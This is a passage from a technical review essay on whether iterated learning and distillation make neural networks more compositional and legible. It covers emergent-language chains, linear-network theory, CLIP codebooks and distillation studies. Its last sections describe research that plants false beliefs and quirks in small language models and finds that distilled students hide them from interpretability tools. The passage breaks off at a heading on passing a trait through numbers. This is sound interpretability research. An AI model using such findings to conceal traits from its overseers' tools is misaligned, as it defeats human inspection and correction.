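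Perkins then gave each agent a second network that had to recover the meaning from the message, and trained the two together. This stopped the collapse, but the gains from the chain were modest and levelled off after two or three generations. With about 1,000 possible meanings, topographic similarity rose from 0.23 to 0.30 and accuracy on held-out meanings from 97% to 98%. With 100,000 meanings, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

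| 100,000 meanings | Topographic similarity | Accuracy on held-out meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities sent, no chain | 0.22 | 97% |
| Probabilities sent, chain | 0.28 | 56% |
| Letters sent, no chain | 0.17 | 65% |
| Letters sent, chain | 0.28 | 45% |

In the first two rows, the sender passed on its probabilities for each letter during joint training instead of choosing one letter. Perkins suggests that the chain made the sender's messages more compositional while the receiver's interpretation of them became less so. The design may also have contributed. The messages had six letters from an alphabet of four, which allows only 4,096 messages for 100,000 meanings. Letters alone couldn't distinguish every meaning, so some of the information in the first two rows may have been carried by the exact probabilities, which a score based on letters doesn't measure. With five runs per condition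 and large differences between runs, the size of these effects is uncertain, but they are a reason not to judge a chain by topographic similarity alone.

A chain can also fail because of the form of the networks' inputs. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) studied messages describing collections of up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B. The speaker received each collection as a pair of numbers, a picture of the objects, or a list of the individual objects, which it had to count. The chain produced a compositional language from the pairs of numbers, a fairly regular one from the pictures, and neither from the lists.

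Guo and colleagues traced this to the listener. They taught new networks three languages: a compositional one, a holistic one and one developed by a single pair without a chain. Listeners learned the compositional language fastest when the objects came as numbers or pictures, but did better with the single pair's language when the objects came as lists. The chain thus favoured whatever its learners found easy, which depended on the form of the input even though the 35 or 36 possible meanings were essentially the same. Guo and colleagues report only one run of the chain per condition, saying that earlier trial runs had varied little. The learning-speed results are firmer because each test was run ten times.

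This matters for networks whose inputs aren't already separated into properties. Ren and colleagues' speaker received colour and shape separately, so its input already contained the structure that the chain recovered.

In a third kind of chain, networks mostly preserved the language they were given. In *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2021), networks learned to describe paths on a grid, such as two steps up, three left and one down. A language could show the order of the moves by listing them in sequence, by putting a marker word before each one, or by doing both, which is redundant. The first generation learned from an even mixture of three such grammars. People who learn mixed languages of this kind tend to drop the redundancy, but the networks reproduced the mixture for 20 generations, with a slowly growing share of errors. Giving each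 new network only a random half of the examples had almost no effect on the mixture.

When the program selected shorter messages for teaching, the efficient grammar (moves in sequence, no markers) took over within a few generations. Then the networks began leaving out whole moves, and the messages became unintelligible. Nothing in the training rewarded a speaker for being understood, so nothing offset the pressure for short messages.

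Lian and colleagues' results are not fully comparable with those of Ren and colleagues. All three of Lian and colleagues' grammars were already compositional, so the experiment tested whether a chain of networks would make a mixture more consistent. Their networks also trained until performance on test examples stopped improving. If structure comes from stopping early, networks that have time to learn a language well should pass it on largely unchanged.

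### A theory that can be solved exactly

These experiments don't show why many generations are needed. If a partly trained network has learned the regular parts but not the exceptions, stopping one network's training at the right moment might be enough. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) answered this question in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* for a class of networks simple enough to analyse by hand.

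The layers of a linear network only multiply and add, with no ReLU or similar function, so a single table of weights could replace any number of them. Extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, but they change how it learns.

A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks any such table down into modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and has a strength. A mode might link everything that distinguishes animals from plants to the words that apply only to animals. Jarvis and colleagues build on earlier work showing that if training starts from small weights, the patterns stay fixed and only the strengths change. The whole course of training then reduces to one formula per mode. For a network with a single layer of weights, the strength after training for a time t is

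s(t) = a(1 − e^(−δt)) + s₀e^(−δt)

and for a network with two layers it is

s(t) = a / [1 + (a/s₀ − 1)e^(−2λt)]

Here a is the strength of the mode in the training data, s₀ is its tiny starting strength in the network, δ is how much the inputs vary along the mode's input pattern, and λ = aδ. In a chain, the strength one generation reaches becomes the next generation's a.

In the single-layer formula, the speed of learning depends only on the inputs. If δ is the same for all modes, stopping early weakens them all by the same proportion. Suppose each generation learns every mode to 90% of its strength in the training data. Every mode, useful or not, then falls to 59% of its original strength after five generations and 12% after 20, so the chain gradually erases the language without simplifying it.

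A two-layer network learns stronger modes faster. A mode's strength stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply and then levels off, and a strong mode can finish while a weak one has barely started. But the two can also overlap. If two modes have strengths of 1 and 0.5 in the original data, the starting strength is 0.001 and δ = 1, the weak mode is at 39% of its full strength when the strong one reaches 99%. A single network therefore never finishes learning the first mode before it starts learning the second.

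If each generation trains for eight units of time, the weak mode reaches 0.43 in the first generation, then falls to 0.30, 0.08, 0.004 and finally 0.001, its starting value. The strong mode is still above 0.999 after five generations. When a mode loses some strength, the next generation learns it more slowly, so it loses more each time. Jarvis and colleagues prove more generally that one well-timed stop can't be guaranteed to remove only the unwanted modes, but a chain can do so after enough generations.

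Training still has to stop at a reasonable time. In this example, the strong mode has reached only 0.29 after three units of time, and it nearly disappears in the next generation. After 20 units, both modes are fully learned and little changes from one generation to the next. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern with too few and too many steps of imitation.

Adding layers separates the modes further, up to a point. The separation is greatest at 1 − 2 ln(s₀) layers, where s₀ is the starting strength, or about 15 layers when s₀ is 0.001.

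To connect modes with compositionality, Jarvis and colleagues defined a family of datasets in which every object has some two-valued properties and its own identifying number. Each object's label has a compositional part, which depends on the properties, as in "small red square", and a part that is an arbitrary name. In every dataset in the family, the modes that link the properties to the compositional part of the label are the strongest, so a chain can keep them and remove the rest.

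The resulting labels are simple but not neatly divided. One part describes the properties one by one, and the part that used to hold the arbitrary name now holds values that depend on combinations of properties. On Jarvis and colleagues' measure, which compares the number of modes with the number of objects, these labels score as well as the output of a network built by hand to keep the properties separate. But they are harder for a person to read, because some parts stand for mixtures.

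The chain also rewrites only the labels, not the inputs, so it can't stop a network from relying on an object's identifying number to work out the compositional part of the label. A new object has a number that the network has never seen, so the network may mislabel it even though its colour and shape would have been enough. Jarvis and colleagues show that this reliance fades as the number of properties grows, because each added property doubles the number of objects and makes identifying numbers less useful. They call the result weak full systematic generalization. "Full" means that the network relies on the compositional part of both the inputs and the labels, and "weak" means that it does so completely only with infinitely many properties.

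Unlike the experiments, the theory assumes that every generation sees every object, that labels are continuous numbers instead of letters, and that the first generation's data already has compositional structure. It explains how a chain can strip the irregular parts from an already partly regular language, but not how Ren and colleagues' speakers got from random messages to a first trace of structure. That step must involve the errors and inventions that the linear model excludes.

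### More meanings, simple worlds

Recent models have extended neural chains to far more meanings. In *An iterated learning model of language change*, Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024) represented meanings and messages as strings of n zeros and ones. An older version had to compare every meaning with every message before a pupil could become a teacher, which was impractical for strings of more than about ten digits. Without that step, the languages collapsed, as they had for Perkins.

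Bunyan and colleagues also used a similar solution. The pupil learns from its teacher's examples, and in between it practises alone by turning meanings into messages and its own messages back into meanings. The model is semi-supervised, meaning only part of the training uses examples with the right answer attached. If two meanings have the same message, the pupil can't recover both, so practising alone creates pressure for expressivity without a partner or a game.

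Strings of 20 binary digits give just over a million possible meanings. Each pupil saw labelled examples of only 200 of them, plus 600 meanings without messages for practice. The languages still became expressive and compositional in 25 separate runs, though they kept changing from one generation to the next until Bunyan and colleagues enlarged the networks' middle layers. With each added digit, the best number of labelled examples grew by about ten, while the number of meanings doubled.

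The million meanings are combinations of 20 independent yes-or-no facts, which are already separated at the input. The perfect language only has to give each fact its own digit in the message, which amounts to copying the input with the digits reordered and some of them flipped.

*Image, Word and Thought* (Lee, Bullock and Houghton, 2025) replaced the strings with pictures, so the networks had to find the facts themselves. The pictures showed all 128 patterns that a seven-segment calculator display can make, with small random shifts, rotations and changes in brightness. Each pupil trained on labelled pictures of 40 patterns and also practised compressing and reconstructing pictures without messages. In all ten runs with slightly distorted pictures and seven-digit messages, the networks developed languages in which nearly every pattern had its own message and individual digits stood for individual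 segments.

Under stronger distortion, the networks with seven-digit messages failed to recover the segments. Networks with longer messages succeeded, but their languages never fully stabilized. The digits that stood for segments stayed the same across generations, while the spare digits varied with the distortion of the picture and changed meaning with each new pupil. A person could have learned to read the segment digits once but would have had to relearn the spare ones in every generation. Lee and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their compositionality score checks only the seven patterns with a single segment lit, although they also inspected the codes by eye.

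## Iterated learning applied to a network's own hidden layer

A speaker and a listener joined together form a single network with a message in the middle. Splitting an ordinary network at a hidden layer also gives a speaker and a listener. The front part is the speaker, which turns each input into a list of activations. That list is the message, and the back part is the listener, which works out the answer from it. Chains of networks can make messages more compositional, so a chain of front parts might do the same for a hidden layer's activations, which are much closer to what developers want to read than messages between networks are.

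Most of the successful chains used a small alphabet, but activations are continuous numbers. In *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023) addressed this by making the hidden layer behave almost like a row of letters. Ren also led the 2020 experiment with two-letter messages.

### A layer that picks symbols

At the cut, Ren and colleagues insert a simplicial embedding, a kind of layer that Lavoie and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It divides its units into groups and applies a function called the softmax to each group separately. If the units in a group of v have the scores z₁ to z_v, the output of unit j is

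e^(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/τ)

The outputs in a group are all positive and add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 at a temperature of 1, but 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. Each group therefore comes close to picking a single unit, much as each position in a message holds one letter. Because the outputs remain continuous, gradient descent can still train the whole network at once, which is much harder with discrete letters.

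Each generation then has two phases:

1. **Imitation.** A new front part, the student, learns to reproduce the embedding of the previous one, the teacher. The program treats the teacher's outputs in each group as probabilities and draws one symbol per group at random. The student practises predicting these symbols for a limited number of steps.
2. **Task.** The student gets a new back part with random weights, and the two train together on the actual task. The student then becomes the next teacher.

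The first generation has no teacher, so it starts with the task. Imitation creates pressure to compress, and the task creates pressure to be expressive.

Performance on new combinations was much worse when Ren and colleagues always used the teacher's most probable symbol instead of drawing symbols at random. To see why, suppose one group mostly encodes colour. The teacher gives one symbol a high probability for blue circles, but spreads the probability over several symbols for a blue apple, since apples are rarely blue. The student is given the same symbol for the circles every time, while the apple's symbol keeps changing and is hard to memorise. If a draw gives the apple the usual symbol for blue, the student learns it quickly, because its weights already produce that symbol for other blue things.

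They also adapt a calculation by Mobahi and colleagues and reach much the same conclusion as Jarvis and colleagues did with linear networks. Each generation multiplies every component of what the model has learned by d/(c + d), where d is larger for components the model can represent easily, and c is a positive number that depends on how closely the model has to fit. Hard components therefore fade first, but imitation alone would eventually erase the easy ones too.

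### Testing on unseen combinations

The main tests used computer-drawn scenes from the 3dShapes dataset. The floor, the wall and an object each have one of ten colours, and the object has one of eight sizes, which gives 8,000 combinations. The network had to calculate a fixed weighted sum of these four properties from the picture, so it could handle a new combination only if it had worked out the properties. Ren and colleagues ran similar tests on MPI3D, which shows a robot arm, and dSprites, which shows simple black-and-white shapes.

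These are the average errors on unseen combinations over four runs, when the networks had trained on half of all combinations (mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000):

| Training | 3dShapes | MPI3D | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 62.0 | 7.9 |
| Iterated learning only | 7.5 | 57.3 | 3.7 |
| Simplicial embedding only | 5.2 | 57.7 | 7.7 |
| Both | 1.3 | 40.3 | 2.5 |

Using the embedding and iterated learning together works best on every dataset, and much better on 3dShapes. The embedding alone cut the error by a third on 3dShapes, and iterated learning alone cut it by more than half on dSprites, so Ren and colleagues overstate their case when they write that neither helps alone. The method also needs a reasonable share of the combinations. With only 2% of them, results on 3dShapes varied too much between runs to show a clear gain, and none of the networks learned the MPI3D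 task.

Ren and colleagues measured the topographic similarity between the hidden layer and the true properties. With the embedding alone, the similarity levelled off after about 200 passes through the data and then slowly fell. When they added iterated learning, it kept rising and reached a notably higher level. Iterated learning without the embedding did not raise it.

This is direct evidence that the chain reorganised a hidden layer, but it does not show that the layer became legible. The score relies on the researchers' list of properties, and nobody tried to identify what a particular group stood for or changed its symbol to see the effect. Many groups also never settled on a symbol. Ren and colleagues suspect that these groups carry little information about the properties. If so, a reader would first have to find out which groups to ignore.

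More orderly internal representations do not guarantee better answers either. Ren and colleagues also tried a β-VAE, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures under a penalty meant to separate their properties. It seemed to separate some of them, but it did worse on new combinations than a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Molecules, where nobody has the full list

For most real problems, no one knows the right properties in advance, so Ren and colleagues then tested their method on datasets of molecules. In one, a network predicts the results of 128 laboratory tests. Its average precision on structurally unfamiliar molecules rose from 22.6% with ordinary training to 25.7% with the embedding and 28.0% with both the embedding and iterated learning. On another task, predicting whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating, the gains were smaller and came mostly from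 the embedding.

The researchers froze the hidden layer and trained a linear classifier on its activations to detect ten chemical structures, such as benzene rings. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a molecule with the structure above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. For networks trained on the HIV task, the average score was 0.80 with ordinary training, 0.84 with the embedding, and 0.88 with the embedding and iterated learning together. Even an untrained network scored 0.73.

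The choice of task mattered at least as much. Ordinary training on the 128 laboratory tests gave 0.90, more than the full method achieved on the HIV task. The 128-test dataset is about ten times larger than the HIV one, but the score barely changed when Ren and colleagues used a tenth of it. It fell to 0.83 when they used only one of the tests. A network trained to predict the results of many different tests apparently needs a richer description of each molecule, with or without a chain.

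The chain makes training longer because every generation relearns much of what the previous one had learned. Ren and colleagues call this the method's main drawback.

### A shared codebook for pictures and captions

CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, consists of two networks, one that encodes pictures and one that encodes captions. They are trained together on batches of captioned pictures so that each picture's encoding matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. In *Iterated Learning Improves Compositionality in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated this training as a game between a speaker and a listener, and repeatedly replaced one of the players.

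They first gave both encoders a shared vocabulary, called a codebook, which Chen and colleagues had devised in 2023. It contains 16,384 codes, each a list of 512 numbers that the model learns. To encode a picture, the model scores each code by its best match with any patch of the picture. It then sets the weights of the weaker codes to zero and adds up the rest, each multiplied by its weight. It encodes captions the same way, using words instead of patches.

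After 6,000 steps of ordinary training on the smaller of two datasets, the program replaces the caption encoder with one that has random weights. The new encoder is trained to imitate the old one for 1,000 steps while the codebook stays fixed, and then trains normally with the picture encoder for 5,000 steps. The cycle repeats, so the picture encoder has to keep working with caption encoders that have had little training.

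The main benchmarks test whether a model can match a picture to "a girl in white facing a man in black" rather than "a girl in black facing a man in white". For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also trained NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose training includes altered captions like these. The table gives average accuracy in percent on ten such tests and on 18 ordinary image-recognition datasets. The two training sets contained about 3 million and 12 million captioned pictures.

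| Model | Ten tests, 3M | Ten tests, 12M | Recognition, 3M | Recognition, 12M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30.3 | 35.1 | 21.7 | 35.7 |
| NegCLIP | 32.9 | 38.0 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| CLIP with codebook | 31.3 | 36.1 | 24.4 | 38.8 |
| Codebook and resets | 34.4 | 38.1 | 24.2 | 38.5 |

The averages for the ten tests come from the individual scores. Zheng and colleagues report 28.3 for CLIP on the smaller dataset, which is two points too low and overstates the improvement.

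The resets raised scores two or three points above those achieved with the codebook alone, and recognition accuracy barely fell. Accuracy at finding the right caption or picture in a standard collection fell slightly more, from 44% to 42% on the smaller dataset and from 66% to 63% on the larger one. The total number of training steps stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues warn that the random resets can make training unstable, and they do not report how much the scores vary between runs.

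With resets but no codebook, the model scored 28.0 on the ten tests and 21.5 on recognition, no better than ordinary CLIP. This fits the 3dShapes result, where iterated learning did little for a continuous hidden layer. Generations of 6,000 steps worked better than generations of 3,000 or 12,000.

The tests may overstate compositionality. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* describes a benchmark that includes correct altered captions as well as incorrect ones. Ordinary CLIP did 14.9% worse on it than on existing benchmarks, and some fine-tuned versions did up to 38.7% worse. A model can apparently learn to reject altered captions regardless of what they mean. Zheng and colleagues didn't train their model on altered captions, which may help it avoid this problem, but it wasn't among the models tested.

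Zheng and colleagues looked up the five pictures that best matched each code and found codes for horses, crowds and tents. In a picture of a horse and a tent, the horse code ranked in the top 0.04% by weight, the tent code in the top 0.85%, and the crowd code in the top 41%. This is the right order, but with 16,384 codes, the tent code was in about 139th place, so a person reading down the list would find more than a hundred other codes ranked above it.

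Ten people also judged whether 50 randomly chosen codes had a recognisable meaning. On average, they said yes for 44 codes from the model with resets and 39 from the model with only a codebook. Few studies in this line of work test readability with people. This result favours the resets, though the codebook seems to account for most of the readability. Nobody checked whether the participants agreed on what a code meant, or whether removing the tent code would make the model miss the tent.

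### Imitating the picture instead of the message

Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, changed what the student has to imitate. Their sender looks at a picture and sends a string of symbols, from which a receiver reconstructs the picture. Together the two form one network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, with the message at its narrowest point. The framework, called CELEBI, has three parts:

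- The receiver reconstructs the picture after every symbol. Later attempts count for more, but early symbols also have to be useful.
- A new sender doesn't copy its predecessor's messages. It can send anything that makes the old receiver, whose weights stay fixed, produce the same final picture.
- An extra term in the loss pushes the messages for different pictures apart.

The second part gives each generation more freedom to reorganise the code. On 3dShapes, topographic similarity was 0.244 without imitation, 0.257 when senders copied messages, 0.283 when they imitated the final picture and 0.292 with all three parts. On MPI3D, the corresponding figures were 0.133, 0.135, 0.156 and 0.153. These gains are consistent over ten runs, but the codes are far from compositional; the two-letter game, where the properties were already separate at the input, reached 0.99. Compared with the version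 without imitation, the full framework reconstructed 3dShapes slightly better and MPI3D somewhat worse.

Elberg and colleagues also measured how closely each position in the message tracked a single property. On 3dShapes, CELEBI scored 0.112, compared with 0.108 for an earlier communication system and 0.045 for a β-VAE. But a small network named the properties correctly from CELEBI's messages only 45% of the time, compared with 70% from the β-VAE's continuous code. Elberg and colleagues scored only the messages, not the layers that produce them, and left interpretability for later work.

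### Would a bigger network do the same?

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, training ordinary CLIP on 12 million pictures instead of 3 million raised its average on the ten tests from 30.3 to 35.1, slightly above what the codebook and resets achieved with the smaller dataset. This fits poorly with the claim they use to motivate their method, that compositionality does not come from larger models or more data.

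Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested the claim with plain ReLU networks that had no chain, codebook or other special structure. Each task was to imitate a small network whose weights were a mixture of a few tables from a fixed collection. Choosing three of 16 tables, each at one of six strengths, gives 120,960 possible mixtures. The networks received an input and a description of the mixture, and Redhardt and colleagues tested them on mixtures they hadn't seen.

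Larger networks and more training tasks both improved performance, until the networks handled new mixtures almost perfectly. The number of training tasks needed for this grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of tables. Memorising every mixture would take exponentially more neurons. The researchers did not prove that gradient descent finds the compact solution, though it seems to have done so here.

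They then trained a linear decoder to recover the ingredients of each mixture from the third layer's activations. The score is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In networks that generalised well, the decoder scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on new mixtures, however the task had been described. When the description consisted only of worked examples, a linear decoder scored −0.23 applied directly to the examples but 0.90 applied to the hidden layer, so the network had computed the ingredients from the examples. Networks that failed to generalise lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input listed the ingredients.

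The link is weaker in large image generators. Redhardt and colleagues gave four of them prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The better a linear decoder could recover the parts of a prompt from the activations, the more often the picture matched the prompt. Differences in decodability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success across types of prompt.

But more data doesn't always help. Redhardt and colleagues' networks failed on the missing mixtures when some tables never appeared in training together with the others. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested the effect of the number of pictures separately from that of the number of combinations. Even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations, an image classifier's accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on unseen combinations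 than on familiar ones. Showing it more combinations worked much better.

The hidden layer changed along with the results. Once the classifier had seen about a quarter of the combinations, a linear decoder could identify the individual properties. The activations for a combination became close to a sum, such as one vector for "red" plus another for "square", only when the classifier had seen more than three quarters. This structure makes new combinations easy to handle because their vectors can be calculated from those of familiar ones. For example, the vector for a blue square is the vector for a blue circle plus the one for a red square minus the one for a red circle. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with this structure and under ideal conditions, two combinations per value are enough to handle all the others. They found only part of this structure in CLIP and in DINO, a family of vision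 models from Meta.

So scale can be enough if the extra data brings new combinations. This condition is hard to meet with photographs, because even a collection of 400 million captioned pictures has few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple.

It is much less certain whether scale also makes networks legible. A linear decoder finds a direction that may involve every neuron in the layer, and it only works for properties that someone has labelled in advance. Neither study tested whether changing the activations along such a direction would change the output as expected. Codebook entries have the advantage of not needing labels, because a person can look up the pictures that match a code. Nobody has yet compared the legibility of a network trained with resets to that of a larger network trained with the same amount of compute.

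This method remains untested on large language models. Ren and colleagues left them to future work in 2023, but suggested that a large student could start from a pretrained model instead of random weights, which would avoid the part of a reset that takes the most compute. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), draws on a 2024 paper that applies the theory of iterated learning to language models, but that paper is about how biases grow from one model to the next, not about making hidden layers easier to read.

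## Distillation from teacher to student

In most of these chains, a new network imitates an old one. Distillation also trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Typically the student has fewer weights than the teacher, and the imitation happens only once. Developers already distil models to save computing, so if distillation also made networks more legible, the improvement would require almost no extra work.

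### What the teacher's mistakes reveal

An image classifier uses the softmax to turn its class scores into probabilities. Ordinary training compares these with a label that puts 100% on the right class. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) point out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that a trained network's probabilities for the wrong classes contain information that the label leaves out. For example, a network has a very small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but a much smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot.

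Such small probabilities barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of the softmax. Suppose a teacher sees a border collie and gives a score of 10 to "border collie", 6 to "German shepherd" and 0 to "valley". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004%. At a temperature of 4, they are 69%, 25% and 6%, which makes the resemblance between the two dogs a substantial part of what the student has to reproduce. These softened probabilities are called soft targets. The full loss is

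L = (1 − α) · CE(y, p) + α · T² · CE(q_T, p_T)

where y is the correct label, p is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, and p_T and q_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at temperature T. CE(a, b) is the cross-entropy, −Σ aᵢ ln bᵢ, which is smallest when b equals a. The number α sets how much the teacher counts relative to the label. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients from the soft targets roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this.

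Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test set with ordinary training and 74 with soft targets, close to the 67 of its larger teacher. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could learn about 3s because the soft targets showed how much each of the other digits looked like one.

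### Counting units that match human concepts

These results concern only the outputs. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue that soft targets should also make a student's representations easier to interpret. Because a teacher gives similar targets for a border collie and a German shepherd, the student can lower its loss by learning what dogs have in common.

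To test this, they compared distillation with label smoothing, which also softens the labels but spreads the spare probability evenly, so "valley" gets as much as "German shepherd". They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset using ordinary labels, smoothed labels, or a teacher.

They then used network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method uses pictures in which people have outlined objects, scenes, textures and other concepts. For each unit in the network's last convolutional layer, it marks the regions where activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. It then divides the area where these regions overlap a concept's outlined region by the total area the two cover. If the result exceeds 5%, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. The table gives averages over three runs.

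| | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concept detectors | 275 | 219 | 312 |
| Object detectors | 146 | 107 | 155 |
| Scene detectors | 41 | 45 | 74 |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 70.1% | 70.8% |

Label smoothing improved accuracy slightly but reduced the number of detectors, so softer labels alone don't explain the gain from distillation. Five other kinds of distillation produced between 283 and 316 detectors. The highest number came from a teacher with the same architecture as the student, so the teacher doesn't have to be larger.

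The gain is less impressive in detail. Han and colleagues emphasise objects, but scenes account for 33 of the 37 additional detectors. The number of units they classify as matching a single concept rose only from 162 to 166. An overlap of 5% is also a low bar. Network dissection gives units names that people understand, which is only half of what legibility requires. The experiment did not test whether switching off a "dog" unit made the network worse at recognising dogs.

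### Fewer parts, busier parts

Later studies suggest that distilled networks are more compact, though not necessarily easier to interpret. *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared 20 distilled ResNet-18 networks with 20 trained in the ordinary way and 20 larger teachers. It took the main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer as its features, and grouped similar features across networks. The distilled networks used about 60 features per picture, the teachers 59 and the ordinary networks 71.

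These figures count every feature used by at least one of the 20 networks. Kang and Kim extracted only 50 features from each network, so no single network could have used 71. The lower number for distilled networks may mean that each network uses fewer features, or just that the networks resemble one another more. Kang and Kim didn't test whether the features meant anything to people.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, traced the circuits that two language models use to continue a series of numbers scattered among other words. The teacher, GPT-2, has 12 layers, and the student, DistilGPT2, has six. The student depended more heavily on fewer components, and some of them combined jobs that separate components did in the teacher. The student also had no counterpart to a teacher component that keeps track of earlier numbers. Haskins and Adams found similar patterns in two other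 pairs of models. A circuit with fewer components is quicker to trace, but its components are harder to label if they each do several jobs.

The same thing can happen to individual neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes distilling a sparse model into a dense one. About 80% of each teacher neuron's footprint fell on roughly 20 student neurons, but each student neuron took on many of the teacher's features. Superposition predicts this when a network has to fit many features into less space.

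A small study of heatmaps also fits poorly with Han and colleagues' explanation. If information about similar classes makes networks more legible, giving the teacher more weight should help. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (Czufarow and Babin, 2026) varied this weight, α, while distilling a large ResNet into a smaller one, and measured how well heatmaps of the regions that influenced an answer matched the outlines of objects. At α = 0.1, the student's accuracy was 74.0% and some of its heatmap scores beat those of an undistilled network. At α = 0.9, accuracy fell to 71.6% and all four heatmap scores were worse, one of them by 27%. One score for fine detail fell in every setting. This is only indirect evidence about legibility, because heatmaps show which parts of a picture matter rather than what a unit represents.

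For large language models, distillation may change the internals too little to make them more legible. In on-policy distillation, a common way to train reasoning models, the student writes an answer and learns from the probabilities the teacher would have given each next word. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared a student with 1.5 billion weights before and after this training, using a separate network that learns one dictionary of features shared by several models. In tests with three teachers, the student gained no new features and did not pick up the ones specific to the teachers. For more than 98% of the student's frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20%.

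### How much ability survives

Distillation usually makes a student more capable than it would have been without a teacher, as the digit and ImageNet results show, but the student often remains well below the teacher. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised a student's average score on competition mathematics from 9.7% to 17.6%, or to 22.0% if the student first trained on the teacher's written solutions. The teacher scored 36.3%.

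Part of the gap may come from the student's limited width. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses the theory of superposition to predict a minimum loss for a student of a given width. A narrow student has to drop the least important features, and further training cannot bring them back. The predictions matched results from toy networks in 48 configurations. Compression therefore conflicts with legibility, because a smaller student has to drop features or pack them more tightly.

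### Planted traits in 96 students

Unlike these studies, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, checked tools' readings of a network against a known answer. They planted harmless traits in small language models and tested whether interpretability tools could find them. The three traits were a set of false beliefs about baking cakes (such as that the oven should be at 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

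They planted the traits in two models of about one billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, by seven methods. Six of these started from a finished model and continued its training on one of three kinds of material, each with and without unrelated data:

- example conversations that display the trait
- documents, such as news articles, that assume or describe it
- pairs of answers, with the model trained to prefer the one that displays it

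The seventh method added the trait during the preference training that is normally part of building the model. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same trait displayed it about equally often, because a more obvious trait would be easier to find.

These models then served as teachers. Each student began as a clean copy of the other model (Gemma for an OLMo teacher, OLMo for a Gemma teacher) and trained on answers written by its teacher. The researchers matched students to their teachers on how often the trait appeared. They trained 96 students and reported results for 87. Of these, 75 had teachers with planted traits, and 12 had teachers that were only instructed to display the trait.

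The researchers used four tools, all of which use the difference between the altered model's activations and the original model's. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words, and another language model guesses the trait from its descriptions. Activation steering adds the average difference to the activations while the model writes, and a language model guesses the trait from the resulting text. The logit lens converts the difference directly into the words it makes more likely, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers.

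The activation oracles were the only tool applied to every student. They looked only at prompts that had nothing to do with the trait. These are the average rates at which they led to a correct guess:

| Model | Trait recovered |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, trait built into normal preference training | 10.8% |
| Students of trained teachers, all | 16.3% |
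| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preferences | 5.6% |

The students' average was lower for every trait and both architectures, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The other three tools showed similar trends on the students the researchers tested.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly planted traits are easy to find partly because the training material's unnatural style leaves its own mark on the activations. A student learns the trait from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't acquire that mark. This would also explain why traits were hard to find when they were part of normal preference training. But although all the students learned from written answers, their scores still depended on how their teachers had been trained, so the answers presumably carry some traces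 of that training.

Distillation didn't always hide the trait. Students whose teachers had only followed an instruction scored relatively high, but some also displayed the trait in unrelated conversations, which makes the trait easier to detect.

The experiment is more useful as a caution about tests with planted traits than as evidence about distillation. It covers three traits and two small models, and the teacher and student always had different architectures. The students also learned from sampled text rather than soft targets, so the results provide little evidence about the loss described above. Most importantly, the experiment measures only how easily a tool can find one recent change. A student whose fondness for submarines is hard to detect could be just as readable as its teacher in every other respect.

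### A love of cats, sent as numbers

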